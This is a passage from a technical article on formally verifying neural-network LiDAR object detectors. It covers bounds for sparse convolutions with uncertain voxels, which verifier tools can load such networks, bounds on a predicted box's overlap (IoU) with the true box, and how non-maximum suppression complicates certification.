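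Networks with and without these masks can be similarly accurate. On handwritten Chinese characters, Graham and van der Maaten measured an error of 4.15% with dense convolution and 4.11% with ordinary sparse convolution. Submanifold convolution had an error of 4.67% but needed 41,000 hidden values, compared with 233,000 for the dense network. But the networks were trained separately, so a certificate for the dense one does not cover the others.

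### When one voxel may be empty

For example, a convolution with kernel weights (1, −2, 1) and no bias acts on a row of three voxels with one feature each, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each feature lies between 0.9 and 1.1 if its voxel is occupied. With all three occupied, the output at the middle voxel is x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. If the third voxel is empty, the output is x₁ − 2x₂, which lies in [−1.3, −0.7]. A single interval that covers both cases is [−1.3, 0.4], about twice as wide as the interval for three occupied voxels.

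A ReLU would remove this particular change because it sets negative values to zero. In a channel with the opposite weights, (−1, 2, −1), however, the range after the ReLU grows from [0, 0.4] to [0, 1.3].

The two kinds of convolution differ when the middle voxel is the uncertain one. With weights (1, −2, 1) again, the results are:

| Voxel that may be empty | Submanifold | Ordinary sparse |
|---|---|---|
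| None | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Third | −1.3 to 0.4 | −1.3 to 0.4 |
| Middle | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 2.2 |

When the middle voxel is empty, an ordinary sparse convolution still computes x₁ + x₃, which can be as large as 2.2. A submanifold convolution outputs zero there, which is already within the range for an occupied middle voxel. With a bias of 1, that range would be [0.6, 1.4], which excludes zero, so allowing for an empty voxel would widen it to [0, 1.4].

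Standard rules no longer apply directly. If m₃ and x₃ are both unknown, the term m₃·x₃ in the formula multiplies an unknown binary value by an unknown feature, so the layer is no longer affine. Each later layer multiplies by the masks again.

### How far the uncertainty spreads

In ordinary sparse layers, one isolated uncertain voxel makes the occupancy of 27 voxels uncertain after the first layer and 125 after the second. This uncertainty stops spreading near voxels that are certainly occupied, because an output is certainly occupied if any voxel under the kernel is. Occupancy therefore tends to become certain on the densely scanned side of a car, although the voxels' features remain uncertain.

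Submanifold layers never enlarge the set of uncertain voxels. An uncertain voxel can still change features further away, but only along chains of neighbouring occupied voxels. Graham and colleagues point out that two clusters of voxels with a gap between them do not affect each other in these layers. An uncertain voxel in the gap can connect them. Suppose voxels 1, 2, 4 and 5 in a row are occupied and voxel 3 is uncertain. Voxel 4 can affect voxel 2 after two layers if voxel 3 is occupied, but never if it is empty. One stray point between a pedestrian and a parked car could connect them in this way, so the verifier has to allow for the voxel being either occupied or empty.

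Detectors also shrink the grid between blocks of layers. Graham and colleagues do this with an ordinary sparse convolution with a 2 × 2 × 2 kernel and a stride of 2, so each output voxel covers eight input voxels. A point that crosses a boundary between small voxels often stays inside the same large one. With 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels and points that can move up to 1 cm, the share of points that can change voxel falls from 71% to 42% after one such layer, 23% after two and 12% after three. Occupancy therefore becomes less uncertain with depth, but the features in the large voxels still depend on which small voxels held points.

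### Ways to bound the layer

The bounds below follow from the formulas for the two convolutions, not from a published method for LiDAR detectors.

Dense conversion gives the verifier a fixed graph by including every voxel in the grid, whether or not a point can reach it. It does not determine the masks, so it still needs one of the methods that follow. It also takes a lot of memory. With 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels and VoxelNet's detection range, the grid has 1,408 × 1,600 × 40 voxels, about 90 million. At 16 features per voxel and 4 bytes per number, one layer takes 5.8 GB, and its lower and upper bounds together take 11.5 GB. Computing a layer requires holding the bounds for both its input and its output in memory, which takes 23 GB. Most tools in the latest verification competition ran on a graphics processor with 24 GB (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification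 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

If the attacker can only move points, most of this space is unnecessary. With a limit of 1 cm, a point can reach (1 + 2/5)² × (1 + 2/10) ≈ 2.35 of these voxels on average, so 100,000 points can reach at most about 235,000. The verifier can build one rule book for all of them and treat the rest of the grid as empty. For submanifold layers with 16 features, the bounds then take about 30 MB per layer. With a limit of 5 cm, a point can reach 18 voxels, and the bounds take up to 230 MB per layer. If the attacker can also add points, the verifier needs the full grid again, because an added point can land anywhere.

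**Interval hull.** The simplest way to treat an uncertain voxel is to extend its feature range to include zero. In the example, x₃ then lies in [0, 1.1], and the interval rule gives [−1.3, 0.4], the tightest possible single interval. The bounds are looser when two masks depend on each other. Suppose one point can fall into either of two adjacent voxels that no other point can reach, and its feature lies in [0.9, 1.1] in either case. If a kernel gives both voxels a weight of 1, their total contribution is between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval bounds give [0, 2.2] because they include the impossible cases where the point is in neither voxel or in both.

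**Masks as variables.** Linear relaxation can retain this link if the mask is one of the unknowns. Call the masks of the two voxels m and 1 − m, with m between 0 and 1. The bounds that 3DVerifier uses for products, applied to a mask m and a feature x between l and u, include

l·m ≤ m·x ≤ u·m.

Adding the lower bounds for the two voxels gives 0.9m + 0.9(1 − m) = 0.9, and adding the upper bounds gives 1.1, both of which are exact.

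Many verifiers have no rule for multiplication, but a ReLU can do the same job. If a value z is followed by a ReLU and never exceeds U, then for m equal to 0 or 1

m·ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − U·(1 − m)).

When m = 1, the extra term is zero. When m = 0, the ReLU's argument is never positive, so the output is zero. Masking a submanifold layer therefore adds only one affine term before the ReLU that already follows the layer. In ordinary sparse layers, the outer mask is 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the number of occupied voxels under the kernel.

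The standard linear bounds for a ReLU are looser here than the product bounds, but still much tighter than the interval result. For the point with two possible voxels, x₃ and x₄ are the features it would have in each, and the argument of each ReLU lies between −0.2 and 1.1. If the lower bounds have slope α = 1, m cancels and the sum is at least x₃ + x₄ − 1.1 ≥ 0.7. The upper bounds give a sum of at most 1.27.

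Once backward substitution reaches the masks, the bound is a linear function of them. The verifier can minimize this function over the occupancy patterns that the points can produce, which gives a tighter bound than letting each mask vary independently. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) does something similar for text, using dynamic programming to bound a classifier's output when synonyms may replace some words in a sentence.

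Case splitting removes the uncertainty about a voxel by setting its mask m to 0 in one case and to 1 in the other. Halving the range of m, as a verifier would do with an ordinary input, leaves some uncertainty because m can still take values such as 0.3. The number of cases can double with every mask. For a car with 100 points in 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels, a 1 cm limit leaves an average of one binary choice per point, or about 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ ways to assign the points. Many assignments leave the same voxels occupied, so the convolution has fewer cases, but usually still too many to try them all.

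A mixed-integer solver can instead search over all the masks at once. Let aᵢᵤ be 1 if point i is in voxel u, and 0 otherwise. If points can move but stay inside the grid, each point must be in exactly one voxel it can reach, mᵤ must be at least aᵢᵤ for every point i, and mᵤ must be at most the sum of aᵢᵤ over all points. If the attacker can also delete up to k points, at most k points may be in no voxel. With the usual encoding of each ReLU and exact constraints for the features, the solver finds the true minimum if it finishes. Its running time can grow exponentially, and α,β-CROWN uses this type of encoding only for smaller networks.

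For the point with two possible voxels, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Bounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval hull | 0 to 2.2 | about two runs over the reachable voxels |
| Linear relaxation, mask inside the ReLU | 0.7 to 1.27 | coefficients for features and masks |
| Linear relaxation, product bounds | 0.9 to 1.1 | the same, plus a rule for products |
| Case splitting | 0.9 to 1.1 | up to twice the cases per uncertain voxel |
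| Mixed-integer encoding | 0.9 to 1.1 | exponential in the worst case |

A sensible combination would be linear relaxation for most masks and case splitting for the few that affect the result most. Memory is still a constraint. The 235,000 reachable voxels have 3.8 million features, so a full table of coefficients between two layers of that size would take 57 TB. Each output of a single convolution depends on at most 27 × 16 = 432 inputs, so most of its coefficients are zero, and storing only the nonzero ones takes 6.5 GB. Each further layer widens the region that an output depends on, so the saving shrinks as substitution proceeds.

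### What current tools accept

Whether a verifier can load a sparse detector directly depends on its support for sparse convolution and scatter, which writes a list of feature vectors to given places in a grid. Of these two operations, PointPillars needs only scatter.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present a verifier that handles 3D convolution. It represents the possible values of a layer as a star set, made up of all

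x = c + t₁v₁ + … + tₙvₙ

whose coefficients t satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In a VolumeStar, the version for video and medical scans, the centre c and every direction vᵢ are whole volumes. An affine layer transforms the centre and each direction and leaves the inequalities alone, so a sparse convolution with known masks would lose no precision. An uncertain voxel does not fit as well. Star sets are convex, so any star set that contains both an empty voxel and one with a feature between 0.9 and 1.1 also contains everything in between.

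Storing a volume for every direction takes a lot of memory. If each coordinate of 100 moved points had its own direction, the 90-million-voxel grid with 16 features would need 300 volumes of 5.8 GB each, or 1.7 TB in total. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits. It verified seven for pixel changes of up to 3/255 and left three undecided, taking about 36 seconds per video. They note that memory and running time grow with the number of frames and the size of the volume.

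The overview of NNV3's main features lists 3D convolution and several graph layers, but not sparse convolution or scatter. The graph layers are the closest match, because the occupied voxels and their neighbour links form a graph. NNV3's GraphStar sets allow uncertain features on a graph's nodes and links, but they have a single set of connections. When a voxel's occupancy is uncertain, the connections are uncertain too.

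α,β-CROWN builds on a library called auto_LiRPA, whose documentation promises bounds for "general computational graphs" written in PyTorch. Its introduction does not mention sparse convolution or scatter. Users can add a missing operation by writing a class that computes its bounds, as auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains. For sparse convolution with uncertain voxels, that class would have to cover every possible rule book, so the user would still have to choose one of the methods above.

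LeCates and Wu's short list of Luna's operations also lacks scatter, multiplication and sparse convolution, but the listed operations can still express a sparse layer in principle. For each of the 27 offsets, a gather step, which selects rows of a matrix, can fetch every voxel's neighbour, or a row of zeros if no point can be there. A linear layer then applies Wₖ, and addition combines the results. With the mask inside the ReLU, this also handles uncertain voxels without multiplication.

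A sparse network's arrays also change size with the number of occupied voxels. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input. Giving every reachable voxel a permanent row avoids this problem by keeping the array sizes fixed. One competition benchmark, which covers neural networks for database look-ups, relies on retraining instead. In the original system, the output of a first network selects which second network to run. Verifiers handle such a switch poorly or not at all, so the benchmark uses one larger network, retrained to replace both stages.

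Binary inputs are less of an obstacle. Another benchmark in the competition converts logic puzzles with up to 100 binary variables into ReLU networks. Each variable can range from 0 to 1, and an extra output becomes positive if any variable is strictly between the two, so the property can exclude those values. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 puzzles. The same encoding would work for occupancy masks, although the benchmark's networks have only one hidden layer.

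### How large a network tools can verify

Verifiers have already handled networks with more parameters than a typical LiDAR detector. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which also won the competition in 2026, proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, and others allow every pixel to change. In a LiDAR detector, 8,000 occupied voxels with 16 features each have 128,000 values, but the dense 5 cm grid has 1.4 billion. The competition's largest input has 1.2 million values and belongs to a network from Collins Aerospace. Tools found counterexamples to all six of that network's properties, so the results don't show that a proof is feasible at that size.

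The competition also includes a camera detector, a reduced version of YOLO that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the detector's 72 properties, which concern the network's raw outputs before NMS.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties of small image classifiers, even though the classifiers were trained to be verifiable and the tool ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each property. Step functions seem to make verification harder still. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers that round their internal values to +1 or −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

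Memory often limits the size of a run. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard bound propagation keeps its weights and coefficients on one GPU. They adapt two methods for training large models so that α,β-CROWN can spread this data over several GPUs. Convolutions also allow a more compact format. The MathWorks documentation for using α,β-CROWN from MATLAB describes an efficient "patches" mode that may not support every architecture and a slower "matrix" mode that supports more. The efficient mode may therefore not support an unusual layer such as sparse convolution.

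None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses LiDAR voxels or sparse convolution. The closest is MetaRoom, which tests image classifiers on camera views rendered from a dense point cloud of a room. For small camera movements, the verifier receives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. These limits form an interval hull around the output of the rendering step, which, like voxelization, can change abruptly. Four tools each proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

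## Bounding a predicted box and its overlap with the true one

Even good bounds on the backbone's output give a verifier only limits on scores and offsets, but the property to prove concerns the predicted box's IoU with the true box. KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist, and Zhou and Tuzel note that the same thresholds apply to both bird's-eye-view and 3D boxes.

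### From network outputs to a box

In VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars, a box's x coordinate and length come from an anchor and two predicted offsets. The other five numbers follow the same pattern:

y = yₐ + dₐ·Δy,  z = zₐ + hₐ·Δz,

w = wₐ·exp(Δw),  h = hₐ·exp(Δh),  θ = θₐ + Δθ.

Here dₐ is again the anchor's diagonal, and θ is the heading, the box's rotation around the vertical axis.

Each formula depends on one network output and increases with it, so a verifier can get exact bounds by evaluating the formula at both ends of the output's interval. For the 3.9 m car anchor, Δl between −0.026 and 0.074 gives a length between 3.8 and 4.2 m. Enclosing the exponential between two straight lines would be less precise. If Δl ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the upper line overestimates the length by half a metre at Δl = 0.

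Rotating a box's heading by 180 degrees leaves the box covering the same region, but VoxelNet's training loss is still large for a prediction that is off by that angle. Yan and colleagues therefore train SECOND on the sine of the angle error, which is zero for a half turn, and add a small classifier that distinguishes front from back. PointPillars uses the same loss. The classifier's output can flip abruptly, but this does not change the IoU because the box stays in place. To guarantee which way a car is facing, a verifier would also have to prove that the classifier's margin stays positive.

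If CenterPoint's heatmap peaks in column i, the centre of the box is at

x = x₀ + s·(i + o),

where s is the width of a map cell and o is a predicted offset within the cell. The network predicts the size as logarithms and the heading as a sine and a cosine. For a fixed peak, these outputs are about as easy to bound as anchor offsets. Suppose the true heading is 0, the sine output stays within ±0.08 and the cosine output is at least 0.95. The heading error is then at most arctan(0.08/0.95), or 4.8 degrees. If both outputs can be zero, the heading can be anything.

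CenterPoint's optional second stage is harder to bound. It reads features at five points of the predicted box, interpolating between neighbouring map cells. When the box is uncertain, the positions of these points are too, so the verifier has to bound the features over every cell that the interpolation could use.

### Matching anchors happens only in training

At inference, the detector decodes its anchors without using the true boxes. Anchors are compared with true boxes only in training, to assign each anchor a target. In VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars, a car anchor is positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.6, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with that box. It is negative if its IoU with every true box is below 0.45. Training ignores the remaining anchors.

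SECOND's anchors are 0.4 m apart. If one coincides exactly with a car, the anchor 0.8 m away along the car's length has an IoU of 0.66 with the car and is positive. At 1.2 m the IoU is 0.53 and training ignores the anchor, and at 1.6 m the IoU is 0.42 and the anchor is negative.

Moving the laser points does not change this matching, which depends only on the anchors and the true boxes. But the matching complicates certified training, in which the loss includes the worst case within the bounds. An ignored anchor has no training target for its score or box, so nothing keeps its bounds tight. At inference, a perturbed point cloud might still give that anchor the highest score, and the certificate would then depend on its box. A training method would have to give these anchors targets too, or prove that they never get the highest score.

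Matching is less reliable for cars at an angle because, as Yin and colleagues point out, anchors with only two headings fit a turning car badly. If a car has exactly the anchor's size and position but is turned by 45 degrees, the rotated IoU between them is 0.41. The anchor then becomes positive only if no other anchor has a higher IoU with the car. CenterPoint avoids the matching but has a similar problem, because only the cell at the true centre receives a box target. If a perturbation moves the peak to the next cell, the detector outputs the box predicted there, which training never corrected.

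### Bounding the overlap from the corners

The published methods for bounding IoU inside a neural network verifier concern camera detectors, whose boxes are aligned with the edges of the image. One example shows how they differ. A car is 4 m long and extends from −2 to 2 m along its own axis. The verifier has shown that the predicted centre is within 0.2 m of the true one and that the predicted length is between 3.8 and 4.2 m. Everything else about the box is exact, so the width cancels out and

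IoU = I / (4 + l − I),

where l is the predicted length and I is the length of the overlap. The front of the predicted box lies between 1.7 and 2.3 m and the rear between −2.3 and −1.7 m.

Naive interval arithmetic bounds each operation separately. The overlap is at least 3.4 m and the distance between rear and front is at most 4.6 m, so the union is at most 4 + 4.6 − 3.4 = 5.2 m. This gives an IoU of at least 3.4/5.2 = 0.65, which is too low to meet KITTI's threshold. The bound combines the small overlap of a short box with the large union of a long one.

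*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact minimum IoU when the predicted box's corners vary independently, using a method later presented as VerifIoU. It shows that moving one edge of the predicted box toward the matching edge of the true box always raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval. An image box has four edges, so there are 16 combinations to check. The example has four combinations, and the worst is a box from −1.7 to 1.7 m, with an IoU of 3.4/4 = 0.85.

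Cohen and colleagues tested both bounds on small networks that output the four coordinates of a single box. One network located handwritten digits and the other located runways in 256 × 256 pixel aerial images. They bounded the coordinates with an existing verifier and counted a box as certified if its IoU stayed at or above 0.5. The table gives the share of runway boxes certified when CROWN bounded the coordinates.

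| Largest change per pixel | Naive IoU bound | Exact over corners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

The exact bound made a large difference and added almost nothing to the running time, since bounding the network took far longer. The pixel changes were tiny, though. A change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Plain interval propagation also gave network bounds so loose that no box could be certified with either IoU bound.

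The paper's naive formula adds the overlap in the union instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint, because with the plus sign the lower bound could never exceed 1/3, yet it certified boxes at 0.5.

Small boxes are harder to certify. Cohen and colleagues found that their runway detector was least stable when the aircraft was far away and the runway looked small. In a LiDAR sweep, a centre error of 0.2 m along both axes reduces the IoU to 0.71 for a 4 × 1.6 m car box and to 0.33 for a 0.8 × 0.6 m pedestrian box, which is below the required 0.5.

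### Adding the overlap to the network

The corner method first reduces the network to four intervals and only then considers the overlap, which discards any dependence between the coordinates. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, instead add layers that compute the overlap area A_I and the union area A_U. They avoid division by rewriting the condition IoU > τ as

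A_I − τ·A_U > 0.

An existing verifier, in their case α,β-CROWN, can then treat the left-hand side as an ordinary output and substitute backwards from it. Each area is still a product of two unknown lengths, so the verifier has to relax that product.

In the example with the car, the width is exact and no such products arise. The overlap is

I = l − ReLU(front − 2) − ReLU(−2 − rear).

Both ReLUs have inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, so each output is at most half of its input plus 0.15. Substituting these upper lines makes the centre cancel out, leaving I ≥ l/2 + 1.7 and

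IoU ≥ (l/2 + 1.7)/(l/2 + 2.3) ≥ 0.86.

This is already slightly better than the exact minimum over independent corners. Splitting the two ReLUs would raise it further.

Elboher and colleagues ran this encoding with a limit of five minutes per case and compared it with Cohen and colleagues' corner method. On the digits, the encoding settled 423 of 680 cases, against 240 for the best version of the corner method that they ran. It settled more only because it found 240 counterexamples, which the corner method does not look for. It proved fewer boxes stable than the corner method, 183 against 240 on the digits and 135 against 263 on the runways. Since no case can have both a valid proof and a counterexample, running both methods would settle at least 480 of the 680 digit cases.

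The results depend heavily on the required IoU. In tests on traffic signs, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the number of proofs from 100 out of 100 to 55 at a pixel change of 0.0001. At a change of 0.01, it raised the number of counterexamples from 4 to 58. KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars is therefore much stricter than the 0.5 that most of these camera experiments use.

### Bounding the overlap from the offsets

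The worst box in the corner method, from −1.7 to 1.7 m, is only 3.4 m long, although the network never predicts a box shorter than 3.8 m. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado et al., 2026) avoids such impossible boxes by minimizing the overlap over the anchor offsets, which determine the box's centre and size. Each decoding formula increases with its offset, so limits on the offsets translate exactly into limits on the centre and size.

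Plotting the rear of the box against its front shows the difference. The corner intervals form a square, while the limits on centre and length cut out a tilted rectangle that fills less than half of it. Brückner and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest IoU occur at one of a few candidate points. For each axis there are 13:

- the four corners of the tilted rectangle;
- eight points where the lines through its sides meet an edge coordinate of the true box;
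- the true box itself.

Combining both axes of an image gives 13 × 13 = 169 candidates. The method discards those that violate the limits and computes the IoU of the rest. In the example, the worst box is 3.8 m long and 0.2 m too far forward. It runs from −1.7 to 2.1 m, so its IoU is 3.7/4.1 = 0.90.

SSD, one of the camera detectors that Brückner and colleagues verify, decodes boxes much as SECOND does. It shifts the centre in proportion to the anchor's size and uses an exponential for the width and height. The method should therefore also work for a LiDAR box with a known heading. A third, vertical axis would bring the number of candidates to 2,197, which still takes little compute.

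The advantage grows with the number of uncertain axes. The table extends the example to width and height, with the same relative uncertainty as length (5% for the centre and 5% for the size).

| Lower bound on IoU | Length | Length and width | Length, width and height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive interval arithmetic | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Exact over corners | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Exact over centre and size | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

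With all three axes uncertain, only the last bound meets KITTI's threshold for cars. It is exact for the given intervals, but those intervals don't account for any link between the offsets. For instance, if the network always predicts a longer box when it moves the centre forward, the true minimum overlap may be higher than the bound.

### What IoUCert proved about camera detectors

Brückner and colleagues built IoUCert into a verifier called Venus, which also uses branch-and-bound. They tested it on SSD, a reduced YOLOv2 and YOLOv3-tiny, using 50 images per model that the model handled correctly. Their SSD has 11.3 million parameters and detects runways in images of 128 × 128 pixels. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, IoUCert proved 40 images robust and found the other 10 not robust, taking about 12 minutes per image on average. At 0.3, it proved only 9 robust. For YOLOv3-tiny, which has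 8.7 million parameters and uses the same image size, it proved all 50 robust at 0.1 and 42 at 0.3.

These networks are much closer to real detectors than the earlier ones, but the perturbations are simple. A change in brightness or contrast involves one unknown number, whereas moving every point in a sweep involves 300,000. Branch-and-bound can split a range of brightness into small pieces, but no comparable shortcut exists for moved points.

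To make verification feasible, Brückner and colleagues also replaced every max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling, which is linear. A certificate for the new network does not cover the original. Accuracy fell only slightly, from a mean average precision of 41.7% to 40.9% for YOLOv3-tiny at 64 × 64 pixels. The change made a large difference to verification, as these results for 50 images show.

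| Brightness change | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 proved, 10 s each | 48 proved, 556 s each |
| 0.1 | 50 proved, 20 s each | 41 proved, 970 s each |
| 0.3 | 50 proved, 56 s each | 15 proved, 1,602 s each |

LiDAR detectors also take a maximum, over the points in each pillar or voxel, so a similar replacement might help them. I know of no test of this on a LiDAR detector.

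The tighter IoU bounds hardly affected the running time. They narrowed the IoU range by more than 50%, but for SSD with brightness changes of up to 0.1, the average time was 731 seconds, compared with 739 for the corner method. Branch-and-bound shrinks the intervals anyway, and each pass through the network takes far longer than the IoU step. Cohen and colleagues measured their large improvement in tests without branching. A LiDAR network may be too large for more than a few branches, in which case a tight IoU bound would matter more.

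All three camera methods assume an image with a single object. Cohen et al. and Elboher et al. leave NMS to later work, while IoUCert bounds every box that could have the highest score but does not address interactions between several objects. CenterPoint also has an anchor-free head, which is a type of component that Brückner et al. list as still hard to handle with current verifiers.

### When the heading is uncertain

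The argument behind these bounds holds only for aligned boxes, but LiDAR boxes can be rotated. For aligned boxes, the overlap area is the overlap in length times the overlap in width, so each axis has its own short list of candidates. When the headings differ, the overlap is a polygon with up to eight corners, and each corner can depend on the centre, length, width and heading together.

Checking only the ends of each interval is no longer sound. If a predicted box has the same centre and size as a 4 × 1.6 m car, its IoU is 1 at a heading error of 0 or 180 degrees but 0.25 at 90 degrees. A heading error of 10 degrees lowers the IoU to 0.80, and one of about 16.5 degrees lowers it to 0.70.

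One sound approach is to find a rectangle that fits inside every possible prediction and use its overlap with the true box as a lower limit. This limit is very loose for long boxes. For a car with an exact centre and size and a heading error of up to 5 degrees, the best rectangle aligned with the true box gives a lower limit of 0.63 on the IoU, while the exact minimum is 0.89.

A better bound comes from the area that a box can lose by turning. It follows from simple geometry and is not taken from a published verifier. When a box turns by a small angle φ around its centre, half of each edge moves inward. An edge of length w sweeps out an area of φ·w²/8 on that half, with φ in radians. Adding up all four edges gives φ·(l² + w²)/4, and larger turns are just a series of small ones. If I₀ is now the overlap area at the true heading, the overlap after turning by up to φ satisfies

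I ≥ I₀ − φ·(l² + w²)/4.

The predicted box's area, l·w, does not depend on its heading, so the lower limit on I gives a lower limit on the IoU. For the car with an exact centre and size, this limit is 0.88 at 5 degrees, close to the exact value of 0.89.

The rule also works when the centre and length are uncertain. In the running example, with a width of 1.6 m, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.79 if the heading can be off by 5 degrees. The worst case is now the longest box, 4.2 m, since a longer box loses more area when it turns. At 10 degrees the bound is 0.69, just below KITTI's threshold.

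For wider ranges, the verifier could choose a set of sample boxes, compute each one's exact overlap with the true box by clipping one polygon against the other, and subtract the most by which the overlap could shrink for nearby boxes. Moving a box by δ along its length reduces the overlap by at most w·δ, as does shortening it by δ. Moving it sideways by δ reduces the overlap by at most l·δ. But a footprint has five uncertain parameters, so ten values of each would require 100,000 polygons for every candidate box. Splitting only the heading and the parameters with the widest intervals would take less computation.

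The boxes stay upright, so the volume they share is the overlap of their footprints times their overlap in height. A verifier can bound these two overlaps separately and multiply the bounds. COMMIT, a certification method based on random noise, also bounds the IoU of 3D boxes.

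## Non-maximum suppression when scores and boxes are uncertain

A tight IoU bound on a predicted box is of little use if non-maximum suppression (NMS) then deletes the box, so a verifier also has to prove that this box, or another good one, remains after NMS.

The usual NMS algorithm is greedy. It handles each class separately, in these steps:

1. Discard every box whose score is below a fixed minimum.
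2. Move the highest-scoring remaining box to the output.
3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box reaches a threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain.

After the first filter, the result depends on which of two boxes has the higher score and whether their IoU reaches the threshold.

Suppose a detector predicts three car boxes, A, B and C, all 4 m long and equally wide. They point the same way, and their centres lie at 0, 1.2 and 2.4 m along that direction. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 2.8/5.2 = 0.54, while A and C have an IoU of 1.6/6.4 = 0.25. The NMS threshold is 0.5, and B matches the real car exactly.

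| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Boxes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | B |
| Altered input | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | A and C |

B's score fell by 0.02, and the detector now reports two cars instead of one. Neither box reaches the IoU of 0.7 that KITTI requires, so the detector has missed the real car and added two false positives. A and C barely overlap, but C survives only because A suppressed B first. A verifier therefore can't determine whether C survives by checking only C and the winning box.

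The overlap decision is just as abrupt. If A's centre were 1.33 m from B's, their IoU would be 0.501 and B would suppress A. One more centimetre would lower the IoU to 0.498, and both would survive. Six overlapping boxes on one car have 720 possible score orders and 15 pairs whose IoU may or may not reach the threshold.

In *Daedalus*, an early attack on NMS, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) altered images so that a camera detector's boxes shrank and stopped overlapping, which raised the detector's false positive rate to 99.9%. Other attacks flood NMS with boxes to slow it down, because its running time can grow with the square of the number of boxes (*Event Burst Trigger*, 2026). A certificate about the final boxes does not cover such delays.

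### When the scene has one object

The highest-scoring box always survives NMS, so Brückner and colleagues avoid modelling the algorithm in their camera verifier, IoUCert. Because score bounds usually don't determine which box will rank first, the verifier keeps every box that could. These are the boxes whose upper score bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound among all the boxes.

Suppose one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9, a second between 0.7 and 0.8, and a third between 0.3 and 0.6. The highest guaranteed score is 0.7, so the first two boxes are candidates and the third can never win. The proof succeeds if every candidate has the right class and enough overlap with the real object, and if the winning score is certain to pass the minimum score. If only some candidates are acceptable, the verifier splits the problem into cases, which narrows the score ranges and usually leaves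 fewer candidates.

A certificate from this rule shows that the original detector finds the object, but not that it reports nothing else. Brückner and colleagues define a correct result as exactly one output box, but the rule checks only the top box, and NMS might also keep a second, false box elsewhere in the image. They argue that reporting only the top box loses no generality, yet their proof includes a case where this simplification turns a wrong result into a correct one.

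The rule fails when there are several objects. If one car's boxes score around 0.9 and another's around 0.7, all the candidates belong to the first car, so the detector could lose the second without the rule revealing it. If the score ranges overlap, boxes from both cars become candidates, and no single real car can match them all. Restricting the rule to boxes near one car isn't enough either, since a higher-scoring box from outside that group might suppress the group's highest-scoring box.

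### A test that covers several objects

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, address this problem for YOLO, a family of camera detectors. They want to prove that a real object does not disappear, meaning that at least one final box has the right class and an IoU of at least τ with it. Instead of following the greedy loop, they describe its result with three rules:

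- Every kept box has a score of at least ι.
- If NMS deletes a box that scores at least ι, it keeps another box of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least η with the deleted one.
- Any two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

If no scores are tied, only one set of boxes satisfies all three rules. With the original scores in the three-box example, that set cannot be A and C, because neither scores high enough to suppress B.

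Let Z be a set of network outputs that the verifier must consider. A box is safe if two conditions hold for every output in Z. First, the box has the right class, a score of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the real object. Second, every box that could delete it also has an IoU of at least τ with the real object.

One safe box is enough to prove that the object never disappears, so the verifier doesn't have to work out the whole chain of deletions. If NMS keeps the safe box, the detector has found the object. If NMS deletes it, then by the second rule NMS kept a box able to delete it, and by the second condition that box is also acceptable.

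Suppose B's score in the three-box example can be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.81. A can then outscore B and delete it. A's IoU with the real car is 0.54, so B is safe for τ = 0.5 but not for τ = 0.7.

The test can fail to certify a secure object. Suppose two boxes both fit a car well, and whenever one drops below the minimum score, the other is above it. The car is always detected, but neither box is safe because neither passes the minimum every time.

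For each box, the method finds the box's lowest possible IoU with the real object, and the lowest possible IoU with that object among the boxes that could delete it. The smaller of these two values is the box's certified IoU, and the object gets the highest certified IoU among all boxes.

The shared width of two boxes is

max(0, min(right edges) − max(left edges)).

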